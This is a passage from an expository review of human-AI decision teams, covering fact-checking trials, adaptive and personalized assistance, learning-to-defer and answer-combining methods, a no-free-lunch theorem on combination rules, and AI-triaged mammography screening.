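In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without help. They were right 75.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote among the several people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Routing by model confidence, which here means using the majority vote on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest,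 gave 89.3% accuracy, significantly better than the AI alone.

The second wave tested whether the AI could also help people with the sentences it was least sure about. The AI was worse at judging these sentences than the people it would be helping, but its search could be good even when its verdict was wrong. The structure of its output let the researchers show some parts and hide others. They set up ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the output, and one saw a "debate" between two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

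Only one form of help significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. It showed people the AI's search results and selected quotes, without its reasoning, verdict or confidence. Accuracy rose from 69.3% without help to 73.3% (p = .023). The paper's appendix gives the unaided figure as 67.3%, which fits the breakdown by AI accuracy better, so the gain may have been closer to six points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
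|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The paper does not state the 45%, but the other figures in that row imply it.)

Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts together helped most when the AI was right (about 15 points) and did the most harm when it was wrong (about 16 points). This is probably because accepting a verdict that comes with an argument takes less work than checking it, so people move toward the AI's conclusion whether or not it is correct. Because the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, the gains added about 9 points to the total and the losses took away more than 6. The net gain was not statistically significant.

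A quote can also help when the AI finds a relevant passage but draws the wrong conclusion from it, because a person who sees only the passage can still draw the right one. Jain and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that they classed the AI as wrong based on its final verdict, even if the evidence it had gathered was sound.

In the other groups, a wrong AI verdict significantly reduced accuracy when it came with a confidence score or reasoning, but not when it was shown alone. Search results without selected quotes neither raised nor lowered accuracy, so the AI seems to have helped by choosing the quotes. The debate also made no difference, perhaps because it gave people too much to read.

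The evidence result is less secure than it looks. The researchers compared nine forms of help with the same unaided group. Even if none had any effect, the chance that at least one would reach p = .023 could be as high as 21%. The difference was also no longer significant when workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Those with evidence then scored 72.4% and those without help 68.9%. The bonus did not protect people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts from its mistakes. Unlike the court assistant, every form of help made people slower.

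The researchers then ran the evidence design again with a larger group to get enough ratings for majority votes. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the AI combined with unaided people. The combination achieved complementarity even though the AI is much better than people at this task overall. This result depended on both the evidence and the routing. Even with help, people who rated all the sentences did not beat the AI.

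Evidence may not account for all of the last two percentage points. The 89.3% came from people in the first wave, while the 91.3% came from a group that was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of them had already practiced the task.

### When people get better at the task

A third wave tested the designs on the same pool of workers, now more experienced, in four groups of about 470 people each. Unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences it was 74.1%, slightly higher than people had scored with evidence in the second wave. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, though weaker workers may also have dropped out.

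Evidence no longer helped, as people who saw it did not differ significantly from unaided people (p = .647, in a test that included sentences with confidence up to 70%). Showing the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). With more skilled people, the AI's correct verdicts could raise accuracy less and its wrong ones could lower it more.

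This is evidence against keeping any design permanently. The best choice in the second wave had no measurable benefit in the third, and a design that had looked harmless on average now did worse than no assistance. This did not require any change to the AI or the screens. An organization that ran one careful trial with new staff and then kept the winning design for years could slow down its experienced staff for no gain, or make them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance has to keep adapting as its users improve.

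A defender of fixed assistance can reply that showing only evidence is still a safe default. It helped newer workers and did not measurably harm experienced ones. It also did at least as well as the alternatives when the researchers combined the third wave's majority votes with the AI's verdicts. Accuracy was 90.5% with evidence, 90.3% without help and 88.9% with the full output, all higher than the AI alone. An organization that has high turnover, or does not know how skilled its staff are, could reasonably choose evidence for everyone.

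The claim in that reply is more modest than the original one. A safe default avoids harm, but it may not be the best help for anyone, and in this case it slowed experienced workers without making them more accurate. Whether a default is safe also depends on the task. The law students did well with a design that showed verdicts beside the evidence, but that design led people into error on the hardest fact-checking sentences. The two studies differ in many ways, but one important difference is that the court assistant was right about 93% of the time, while the fact-checking AI was right only 60.5% of the time on those sentences. A design chosen for one level of AI accuracy may be wrong for another, even within a single job, if the AI is much more reliable on some cases than on others.

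## The view that assistance should adapt to the person and the case

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking trials suggest a reason to vary assistance from case to case. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. A system that could identify, even roughly, which sentences the AI had judged correctly could show the verdict on those and withhold it on the rest.

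Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that no single form of assistance is likely to be best in all situations. Designers can use alternatives to the plain recommendation, such as cognitive forcing or showing only an explanation, but each has drawbacks. The best choice depends on the circumstances, such as how confident the AI is, and on how readily the person engages with what the AI shows them. It also depends on whether the goal is an accurate decision now or a more skilled person later. Buçinca and Swaroop had already studied one such circumstance, time pressure, with Krzysztof Gajos and Finale Doshi-Velez.

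Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* that people with different expertise may need different support on the same case, so a system should learn which form of help suits each user.

Supporters of this view also connect it to regulation. Many policy frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, call for human oversight of high-stakes AI, on the assumption that a person will reduce the system's errors. In a 2026 article from Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca and Gajos argue that this oversight can fail if nobody designs how the person and the AI interact.

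### How withholding advice can raise accuracy

The worked example from the first section shows how adaptation could produce complementarity. Suppose the 30 disagreements between the person and the AI fall unevenly into two kinds of case:

| | Only the AI right | Only the person right |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the AI | 18 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar to the AI | 2 | 8 |

Someone who follows the AI readily (q = 0.8, r = 0.4) scores 80 when given advice on every case, the same as the AI alone. On the unfamiliar cases, the advice leads them to correct an average of 1.6 wrong answers but abandon 4.8 right ones. If the system withholds advice on those cases, the score rises to 83.2, which is complementarity. The score improves because the person sees less misleading advice, although they are no better at judging it.

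The same rule would lower the score of someone more discerning. A person with q = 0.6 and r = 0.9 scores 81 with advice on every case. On the unfamiliar cases, the advice corrects 1.2 of this person's wrong answers and turns 0.8 of their right answers wrong, so withholding it there would reduce the score to 80.6. The best rule therefore differs between the two people, even though the cases and the AI are the same.

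For each person and kind of case, advice is worth showing when:

q × P(only the AI is right) > (1 − r) × P(only the person is right)

This is the condition for outperforming the unassisted person, applied to one kind of case instead of the whole set. To use it, a system has to sort cases well enough and predict how this person will respond, both of which are difficult. In Bansal and colleagues' study, most of the AI's low-confidence recommendations on reviews were right, so withholding them all would have removed more good advice than bad. Whether that would have improved decisions depends on how well people judged those reviews without the AI.

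### What can change, and in response to what

An adaptive system can change whether help appears, what it contains and when it arrives. It can base these changes on the case, using signals such as model confidence, difficulty or the topic of the question, or on the person, using signals such as their accuracy on earlier questions or their need for cognition. It can also use the person's own first answer to the current case. A system can withhold a recommendation because the AI is unsure without knowing anything about the user, but to withhold it because this user rarely gets such cases wrong, it needs a record of their past decisions and the correct answers.

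Signals about the person are usually harder to obtain. Buçinca and colleagues note that a clinician may find out whether a diagnosis was right only after further tests, so an estimate of the clinician's skill would be slow to update. They also warn that employers could use measures of skill or motivation to discriminate against workers. They recommend letting users set the system's goals and decide which of their characteristics it may track. Fixed assistance avoids these problems because it needs no records of the user's skill or motivation.

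### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

The simplest way to adapt assistance is to leave the advice unchanged and choose only whether to show it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built such a system for predictions about criminal defendants. The person reads a description of a defendant and predicts how likely the defendant is to violate the terms of release. The system then uses the case, the algorithm's risk assessment and the person's prediction to decide whether to show the assessment.

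To learn when an algorithm should advise a person, Noti and Chen used 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made about 500 defendants. They labeled each prediction "advise" if the algorithm had been more accurate than the person, and "do not advise" otherwise. For example, if someone gives a defendant a 30% chance of violating the terms, the algorithm says 60%, and the defendant does violate them, the label is "advise". They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the label for new cases.

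The algorithm was more accurate than the person in only 33.31% of the predictions, so a fixed design that always showed its assessment would have given people an answer no better than their own about two thirds of the time.

The system adapts to the person's latest answer but not to the person. Two people who give the same prediction for the same defendant get the same treatment, whatever their track records. The training label is also only a proxy for what matters, which is whether the person would have improved after seeing the algorithm's prediction. The label records only which of the two predictions was better. In terms of the rule above, the system estimates whether the person or the algorithm is more likely to be right, but it does not estimate q or r.

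Because the system needs the person's first answer, it can only be used when the recommendation comes after that answer. It therefore shares that design's drawbacks, including the risk that people anchor on their first answer. Selective advice could reduce this anchoring, because if advice appears only when the system predicts it will help, people can infer that their first answer may be wrong.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust: AI or Myself?*, made the comparison between the person and the AI more explicit. In an income-prediction task, they estimated both the AI's and the person's chance of being right on each case. A system that uses only the AI's chance has to treat everyone alike on a given case, and adding the person's chance can reverse its decision. If the AI is 70% likely to be right, its recommendation is probably useful to someone with a 55% chance of being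 right, and probably a distraction to someone with an 85% chance.

Both studies reported complementarity, according to Buçinca and colleagues, even though they changed little about the advice itself. However, both depend on a model of how people decide, which has to be built from earlier decisions with known outcomes. Such a model may not transfer to people more skilled than those whose decisions it was built from.

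### Learning each person's best support by trial

A system can also start with no information about a new user and learn as it goes. Modiste, the tool that Bhatt and colleagues developed, does this with a contextual bandit. This is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options, sees the result only of the option it chose, and uses the features of each case to choose better next time. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine.)

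For each new case, such a system goes through four steps:

1. It reads the features of the case, such as its topic.
2. For each available form of support, it estimates how likely this user is to answer correctly with that support on a case like this one.
3. It usually picks the form with the best estimate, but sometimes tries another in case the estimate is wrong.
4. It compares the user's answer with the correct one and updates the estimate for the form it used.

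Over time, one user might come to get a language model's prediction on legal questions and no support on medical ones, while another gets the reverse. Bhatt and colleagues ran experiments with both images and text, in which the forms of support included predictions from a large language model and expert consensus.

Learning which form of support suits each person is slow because the system can use only that person's answers. With three forms of support and two kinds of question, trying each combination five times takes 30 questions. Even then, if one form gives 80% accuracy and another 60%, the better form will be strictly ahead after five tries of each only about 64% of the time. They will be tied about 21% of the time, and the worse form will be ahead the rest of the time. A common policy, learned from many people and applied to everyone, avoids this problem because it can draw on thousands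 of answers before a new user arrives.

Personal policies are therefore worth having only when people differ enough. If the language model is the best support for everyone on legal questions and the expert consensus is best for everyone on medical ones, a common policy can assign the right support from the first question. A personal policy would at best reach the same assignment later, after giving the user worse help. A common policy does worse when one user needs help on the same kind of question that another answers better without it, because any rule for both then gives one of them the wrong support.

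Bhatt and colleagues claim that personal assistance helps under certain conditions, not that everyone should have it. Their simulations identify the profiles of expertise for which personal policies beat policies learned in advance, including policies for the whole population. In their experiments with people, which they describe as adding nuance to the simulations, they find personal policies useful when users benefit from having support across tasks. A policy for the whole population still adapts the help to each case, so if it does as well as personal policies, that counts against personalizing but not against adapting.

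### Learning from recorded decisions

A bandit treats each decision as separate, which is a limitation if help has delayed effects. Showing someone the answer may help them get the current question right but leave them no better at the next one. Reinforcement learning can account for this because it chooses actions for their effect on later situations as well as their immediate result. Buçinca and colleagues used the offline form, which learns from recorded decisions instead of experimenting on current users. This is safer because researchers can inspect the finished policy before anyone uses it, but the policy does not keep learning afterwards.

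Participants had to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictitious person. One was Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who is obese, does little physical activity, and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. His first set was pilates, tai chi and yoga, and his second was running, dancing and rope skipping. An exercise scientist had decided which set was better for each person, and chose the first for Daniel because of his flexibility goal. The simulated AI explained its recommendations with short facts such as "pilates supports flexibility goals". When it recommended the wrong set, its explanation was true but irrelevant, for example that running would make Daniel work as hard as he can.

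The policy could choose among four forms of help: none, explanation only, recommendation with explanation, or a button that revealed both on demand. It based each choice on five variables:

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Person's need for cognition | Low or high |
| Concept that decides the question | Intensity, goal, safety or medical condition |
| AI's answer to this question | Right or wrong |
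| Person's accuracy so far on this concept | Below or above 60% |
| Person's accuracy on three opening questions | Below or above 50% |

This makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states. The third variable stands in for the AI's uncertainty, but it records whether the AI was right, which no working system could know. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say it removed a possible source of confusion from the experiment.

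The system's reward for each choice combines two results:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not. The learning result, d, is 1 if the person later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help. The weight λ balances the two, so only p counts at λ = 0 and only d counts at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, a right answer now followed by a wrong one on the test earns half a point.

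To collect data, the researchers had 142 people each answer 24 questions with varying help and nine test questions without help. Each person saw three of the four concepts. They received one form of help, chosen largely at random, for a block of four questions on a concept, and then answered a test question on that concept. The AI was right 75% of the time.

The researchers then applied Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value, Q, for every combination of state (s) and form of help (a). For each recorded decision, it adjusts the value:

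Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α controls the size of the adjustment. The next state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best form of help in that state. The discount γ controls how much that future value counts.

For the policy that aimed at accuracy, λ and γ were both 0. The reward is then just p, the future drops out, and the update becomes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[p − Q(s, a)]

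Suppose the value of giving no help in some state is 0.50, and α is 0.1. The next recorded person in that state had no help and answered correctly, so the value rises to 0.50 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.55. The one after that also had no help but answered incorrectly, so it falls to 0.55 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.55) = 0.495. The algorithm went through the data 200 times with a shrinking α, and each value settled near the share of people who had answered correctly with that form of help in that state. The final policy picks the form of help with the highest value in each state. If the values in a state are 0.60 for no help, 0.55 for the button, 0.45 for a recommendation with explanation and 0.35 for explanation only, it gives no help.

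The accuracy policy is therefore much simpler than the term "reinforcement learning" suggests, since it is a table of average success rates and does no planning. It also rests on little data. The 142 people made 3,408 decisions with varying help, an average of about 13 for each of the 256 combinations of state and help, and fewer than seven for those where the AI was wrong. A success rate based on seven answers can easily be off by 20 points, so many entries must be unreliable. The overall pattern is more trustworthy, and the main evidence comes from testing the policy on new people.

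When the AI was right, the accuracy policy mostly showed the recommendation with its explanation, and sometimes only the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the policy mostly gave no help to people high in need for cognition, and gave people low in it either no help or the button. These two options were nearly the same for the low group, who had clicked the button only 21% of the time in the recorded data, compared with 52% for the high group.

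### What happened when new people used it

The first test had 316 participants and the second had 964. In each, some people received help from the accuracy policy for their level of need for cognition, and others saw a recommendation with an explanation on every question. The second test added two more comparisons: explanation only on every question, and help chosen at random. It also added a policy that gave accuracy and learning equal weight. These are the shares of assisted questions that people answered correctly:

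| Help | First test, high need for cognition | First test, low | Second test, high | Second test, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| Learning policy | 66% | 68% | 67% | 68% |
| Combined policy | – | – | 72% | 73% |
| Always recommendation with explanation | 67% | 65% | 69% | 67% |
| Always explanation only | – | – | 69% | 70% |
| Random help | – | – | 68% | 68% |
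| AI alone | 71.4% | 71.4% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The accuracy policy significantly outperformed the constant recommendation with explanation in both groups and both tests, by 5 to 10 points. In the second test it also outperformed explanation only and random help. Its advantage over random help rules out the possibility that variety alone keeps people alert and makes them more accurate.

The constant designs left people less accurate than the AI alone, as fixed assistance usually does. With the accuracy policy, people were more accurate than the AI in three of the four groups, and Buçinca and colleagues report complementarity in two of them. In the first test, people high in need for cognition achieved it, with 75% accuracy compared with 59% alone and 71.4% for the AI. In the second test, people low in need for cognition achieved it, with 77% compared with the AI's 73.3%.

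The advantage over fixed assistance is better supported than the advantage over the AI. Both reported comparisons with the AI are statistically significant (p = .006 and p = .01), but the margins are just under four points, and the standard error given for each team's score is three points. A different group achieved complementarity in each test, so neither group has done so twice.

All of these gains depended on a policy that used information about when the AI was wrong. A personalization trial by Swaroop and colleagues also bears on the separate question of how much adapting to the person added.

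Greater accuracy did not seem to come with a worse experience for participants, as it had in the 2021 study of cognitive forcing. In the first test, people high in need for cognition trusted the accuracy policy more than the constant recommendations, and those low in it trusted the learning policy more. The second test found no significant difference in trust or enjoyment for either group, so it gave no sign that users resent adaptive help.

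### Improving people's skill is harder

The learning policy used λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, so it gave weight to later test answers and to rewards almost as far ahead as the end of the session. Suppose its value for a form of help is 10, the person later passes the test question (d = 1), and the best value in the next state is 10.5. With α = 0.1, the new value is 10 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 10.5 − 10), or about 10.14. A form of help can therefore gain value from the next state as well as from its own result.

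Need for cognition clearly affected which help the learning policies chose. To check this, Buçinca and colleagues randomly reassigned people to "low" and "high" groups 1,000 times and learned new policies each time. Only 0.2% of these random splits produced a larger difference between the groups' learning policies than the real split did, compared with about 10% for the accuracy policies. The learning policy for people low in need for cognition favored explanation only, almost regardless of whether the AI was right, probably because the AI's explanations taught true facts about exercise even when its recommendation was wrong.

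The effect on people was weak. In the first test, those low in need for cognition scored 66% on the final unaided questions after the learning policy and 56% after the accuracy policy, a significant difference. But those who always saw recommendations with explanations scored 64%, so the learning policy was not clearly better than fixed assistance. People high in need for cognition scored between 61% and 63% whatever help they received.

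In the second test, the learning policy had no significant advantage over any alternative. People low in need for cognition scored highest, at 66%, after a fixed design that gave only an explanation on every question. They scored 58% after constant recommendations with explanations (p = .04 in a direct comparison). The same people also made more errors by following the AI while they had its help. This fits poorly with the theory behind cognitive forcing, in which overreliance is a sign that people are not thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people may think about a misleading explanation and find it plausible. Some may also have read a favorable fact about one exercise as a recommendation.

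The paper gives two reasons for the weak results on learning. Researchers know of very few forms of help that reliably teach people, so the policy had few good options to choose from. The second test also had only 15 assisted questions, down from 21, which gave people less chance to learn. A 2024 preprint of the study, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the explanations taught facts about exercises, while the task also required weighing a person's goals against their preferences and limits. The policy also had less data on learning than on accuracy, with 3,408 results for accuracy but only 852 test answers after assisted blocks.

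The combined policy shows that accuracy and learning need not conflict badly. Its users scored 72% and 73% on assisted questions, and neither their accuracy nor their learning differed significantly from that of people with the specialized policies. However, the specialized policies did not produce measurably more learning than fixed assistance.

### Switching between two AIs

All of these systems vary how much of one AI's output the person sees. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose changing the AI as well. They start from a problem with AIs trained to do well where people do badly, like the complementary AI in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment. Such an AI may be worse on cases people find easy. A user who sees it fail there may lose trust and ignore it on the hard cases, where it would have helped.

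Their model divides cases by the person's confidence. On confident cases, people always keep their own answer. On unsure cases, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the rate at which it agrees with them on confident ones. Suppose someone is right on half of their unsure cases:

- A complementary AI is right on 90% of the unsure cases but contradicts the person on 40% of the confident ones. The person therefore follows it 60% of the time and gets 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of the unsure cases right.
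- An aligned AI, trained to match the person's judgment, contradicts them on only 5% of confident cases but is right on just 60% of unsure ones. The person follows it 95% of the time and gets 59.5% right.
- A system that shows the aligned AI on confident cases and the complementary AI on unsure ones earns the trust of the first and has the accuracy of the second. The person gets 88% right.

Amin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single AI generally cannot be best at both jobs. They also give a rule for switching between the two without measuring the person's confidence. Switching raised team accuracy by up to 9% over an ordinary AI and up to 6% over a single AI trained for team performance. These gains come from simulations and an image-classification benchmark built on people's recorded accuracy and confidence, not from a trial in which people received the switching advice.

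The proposal relies heavily on the assumption that advice never changes a confident answer. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, however, advice from a language model led many students to abandon the right answer they had been most confident in. AI advice can presumably also correct some confident mistakes, so agreeing with a confident person who is wrong can do harm. An aligned AI would protect confident right answers by agreeing with them, but it would also endorse confident mistakes that a correction might have changed.

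## The view that people and AI should divide the cases

Most of the designs described so far require a person to judge the AI's advice, and many teams lose accuracy at that step. Some researchers would remove it. In one design, the AI decides some cases alone and people decide the rest without its advice. In another, the person and the AI answer every case separately and a formula combines their answers. In both designs, someone who handles advice badly can still be useful because they contribute what they know without it.

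### Routing by confidence

The simplest way to divide cases is to set a confidence threshold. The AI decides every case on which its confidence is above the threshold, and a person decides the others. Take a person who scores 70 out of 100 alone and an AI that scores 80, as in the first section's example, and sort the cases by the AI's confidence:

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI right | Person right |
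|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 64 | 50 |
| Low | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 70 |

If the AI decides the first 70 cases and the person decides the other 30, together they score 64 + 20 = 84. This is complementarity, and the person decides fewer than a third of the cases.

Routing works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. If the two were unrelated, the 30 low-confidence cases would be a random sample. The AI would get about 24 of them right and the person about 21, so routing would score 56 + 21 = 77, less than the AI alone. The confidence does not have to be calibrated, though. An AI that is always overconfident can still be less confident on the cases it gets wrong, and the designer can set a higher threshold to compensate.

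Routing also requires people to lose less accuracy than the AI on the cases that are hard for the AI. In the table, the AI drops from 91% to 53% between the two rows, and the person only from 71% to 67%. Suppose instead that the same cases were hard for the person, who got 57 right in the first row and 13 in the second. They would still score 70 alone, but routing would again score 77. When the AI is more accurate overall, the person has to be more accurate than the AI on those hard cases. This was true in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking project, where routing beat the AI alone.

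### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold ignores how likely the person is to be right. If the AI is 60% confident on two cases, the threshold assigns both to the same decision-maker, even if the person would almost certainly get one right and the other wrong. Learning-to-defer methods train a system to decide who should handle each case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which answers the question, together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. They train both on past cases that include the correct answer and the expert's decision.

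For each case, let s be 1 if the system sends it to the person and 0 if the AI keeps it. The system tries to minimize the average of:

loss = (1 − s) × [AI wrong] + s × [person wrong]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, so the loss is simply the share of wrong final answers. As *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) sets out, the best possible system sends a case to the person whenever:

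P(person is right on this case) ≥ P(AI is right on this case)

Such a system would let the AI decide a case if it had only a 60% chance of being right but the person had a 50% chance, and would pass a case to the person if the AI had an 85% chance but the person had a 95% chance. A person can be more likely to be right than even a perfectly trained AI, because the person may know things that are missing from the AI's data.

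This loss is hard to train on because it jumps between 0 and 1, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it unchanged and the training algorithm can't tell which adjustments would help. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute and proved that the substitute is consistent. This means roughly that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the substitute leads to the same best system as minimizing the original loss.

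*AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, describes designs that learn the classifier and the deferral rule together, instead of training the classifier first and adding the rule afterwards. Learning them together can help when the model is too simple to do well on every kind of case, because it can then give up accuracy on cases the person handles well to gain accuracy on the rest. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) derives how much accuracy training in stages can lose in the worst case, and an image-classification experiment in the paper suggests the problem is more general.

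These methods need records of both the person's unaided answer and the correct answer for many cases. Such records are scarce, and they go out of date as people change. For example, a system trained on data from the first wave of Jain and colleagues' project would probably have sent too few sentences to the third wave's workers, who were more practiced.

### Combining two separate answers

Routing uses only one answer per case, but a formula can combine both. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the outset, and the person's errors are independent of the AI's for any given correct answer, the formula multiplies the person's odds by the AI's. If the person gives "yes" a 70% chance (odds of 7 to 3) and the AI gives it 80% (4 to 1), the combined odds are 28 to 3, or about 90%. If the AI instead gives "no" an 80% chance, the combined odds are 12 to 7 in favor of "no", or about 63%.

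The 90% is justified only if the two opinions are independent. If the person and the AI read the same evidence in the same way, their agreement adds nothing, and 90% is too high. A good formula therefore has to account for how correlated their judgments are.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates this correlation. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same photographs. The model used photographs with known labels to estimate how accurate each party was, how its confidence related to its accuracy, and how strongly the parties' judgments were correlated. It then combined pairs of answers for new photographs.

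The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A person who wants a second opinion may therefore gain more from a network than from another person, even if the network is somewhat less accurate.

Using confidence also improved accuracy. On the most distorted photographs, the combined answers were right 74.8% of the time when the model used both parties' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes, and 63.6% of the time when it used only their chosen categories. If two parties choose different categories and give no confidence, a formula can do little except choose the answer of whichever party is usually more accurate.

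Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in an unusual sense, which requires a person paired with a network to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Two people combined did better than one, so this is normally harder to meet than the higher standard. Mixed pairs met it only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Completely uncorrelated judgments would have allowed a larger gap in accuracy, but still a limited one.

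The method also works with language models. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts it by deriving a model's confidence from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to the model. Unlike routing, combining answers saves no labor, because a person still has to answer every case.

### Why no rule is safe in advance

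Steyvers and colleagues' model needs past cases with known answers. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that without such cases, almost no rule for deciding between the person and the AI is safe, even if both are calibrated. This includes the rule of following whichever is more confident.

Peng and colleagues' theorem covers yes-or-no decisions. A rule takes the probability that each party gives to "yes" and returns an answer, and the same probabilities always produce the same answer. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the less accurate party on any set of cases. This is a far weaker requirement than complementarity, or even than the lower standard when the AI is the weaker party. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party. Any other rule will do worse than both the person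 and the AI on some possible set of cases.

A set of 34 cases shows how this can happen:

| Cases | Correct answer | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. The person gives 40% to five cases, of which two are "yes", and 80% to 15 cases, of which 12 are "yes". The same is true of the AI. Each gets five cases wrong. Following the more confident party means answering "yes" every time, which gets six wrong. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers.

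In the top half of the table, the rule and the AI each make three errors and the person makes two. In the bottom half, the person and the AI swap roles. Peng and colleagues' general proof works the same way. A rule that does not always follow the person must contradict the person at some pair of probabilities. Around that pair, they construct cases on which the rule does worse than the person and no better than the AI. They do the same for the AI, then combine the two sets of cases, so that the rule does worse overall than either the person or the AI.

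In these 34 cases, a rule that answered "no" whenever one party gave 40% and the other 80% would always be right. But in other cases, the correct answer at the same probabilities could be "yes", and the rule would fail. Calibration measures how often each party is right at a given level of confidence, averaged over whatever the other party thinks, so it doesn't determine how often that party is right when the other disagrees.

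The theorem makes one exception, for a calibrated party that is completely certain. Such a party is always right, so following it is safe. This means one party could make all the decisions while the other overrules only obvious mistakes, much as a machine makes the line calls in tennis. A probability of 95% is not enough, because it may be far from accurate in the cases where the other party disagrees.

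The result also doesn't apply when certain other kinds of information are available. If the parties' errors are independent, the odds formula works, and so does majority voting among many people who are each right more often than not. But nobody can assume that a person's errors are independent of an AI's. It is more practical to learn from past cases how often each is right given what both have said, as learning to defer tries to do. Jain and colleagues also had this kind of information, since they had measured people's accuracy on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

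The theorem also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If the goal is instead a probability with low squared error, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate one. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two possible answers. The theorem doesn't show how often a sensible rule will fail in practice. Real cases may rarely resemble those in the table, but a designer has to check this with data.

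### Conditions that apply to any rule

In October 2026, Campagner and colleagues published conditions for complementarity that hold however the final decision comes about. They extend the first section's conditions to cases in which the final decision departs from an answer that both parties share. The conditions compare three quantities:

- **Human correction** is the number of cases in which siding with the person against the AI was right, minus the number in which it was wrong.
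- **Algorithmic correction** is the same for siding with the AI against the person.
- **The penalty** is the number of cases in which the team abandoned a shared right answer, minus the number in which it replaced a shared wrong answer with the right one.

A team achieves complementarity if and only if human correction and algorithmic correction each exceed the penalty. In the spinal X-ray study, human correction was 45 − 9 = 36, algorithmic correction was 38 − 5 = 33, and the penalty was 16 − 10 = 6. The team therefore got 30 more of the 288 decisions right than the AI and 27 more than the unaided clinicians.

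For routing in yes-or-no tasks, the penalty is zero because the final answer always comes from either the person or the AI. The conditions then require people to be more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive and less accurate on the cases the AI keeps. In the routing example, people get four more right than the AI would have on the 30 cases they receive, and the AI gets 14 more right than people would have on the 70 it keeps. Routing therefore gets 84 of the 100 cases right, four more than the AI alone and 14 more than the person alone.

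Campagner and colleagues let the rule depend on details of the situation as well as on the two answers. Peng and colleagues had proved that rules using a separate probability for each case cannot guarantee success. Campagner and colleagues consider the extra details necessary because they read this theorem as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for a uniform rule based only on the parties' accuracy, which overstates the result. Their own conditions do not guarantee success either. These conditions explain where a team's score came from once the right answers are known.

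### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomized trial in Swedish breast screening used AI to set how many radiologists read each mammogram, but left the screening decisions to the radiologists. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second can see the first one's assessment. In the trial's AI group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

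An interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how unevenly the cancers were spread among the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| AI risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 |

(The AI gave no score for another 306 examinations.)

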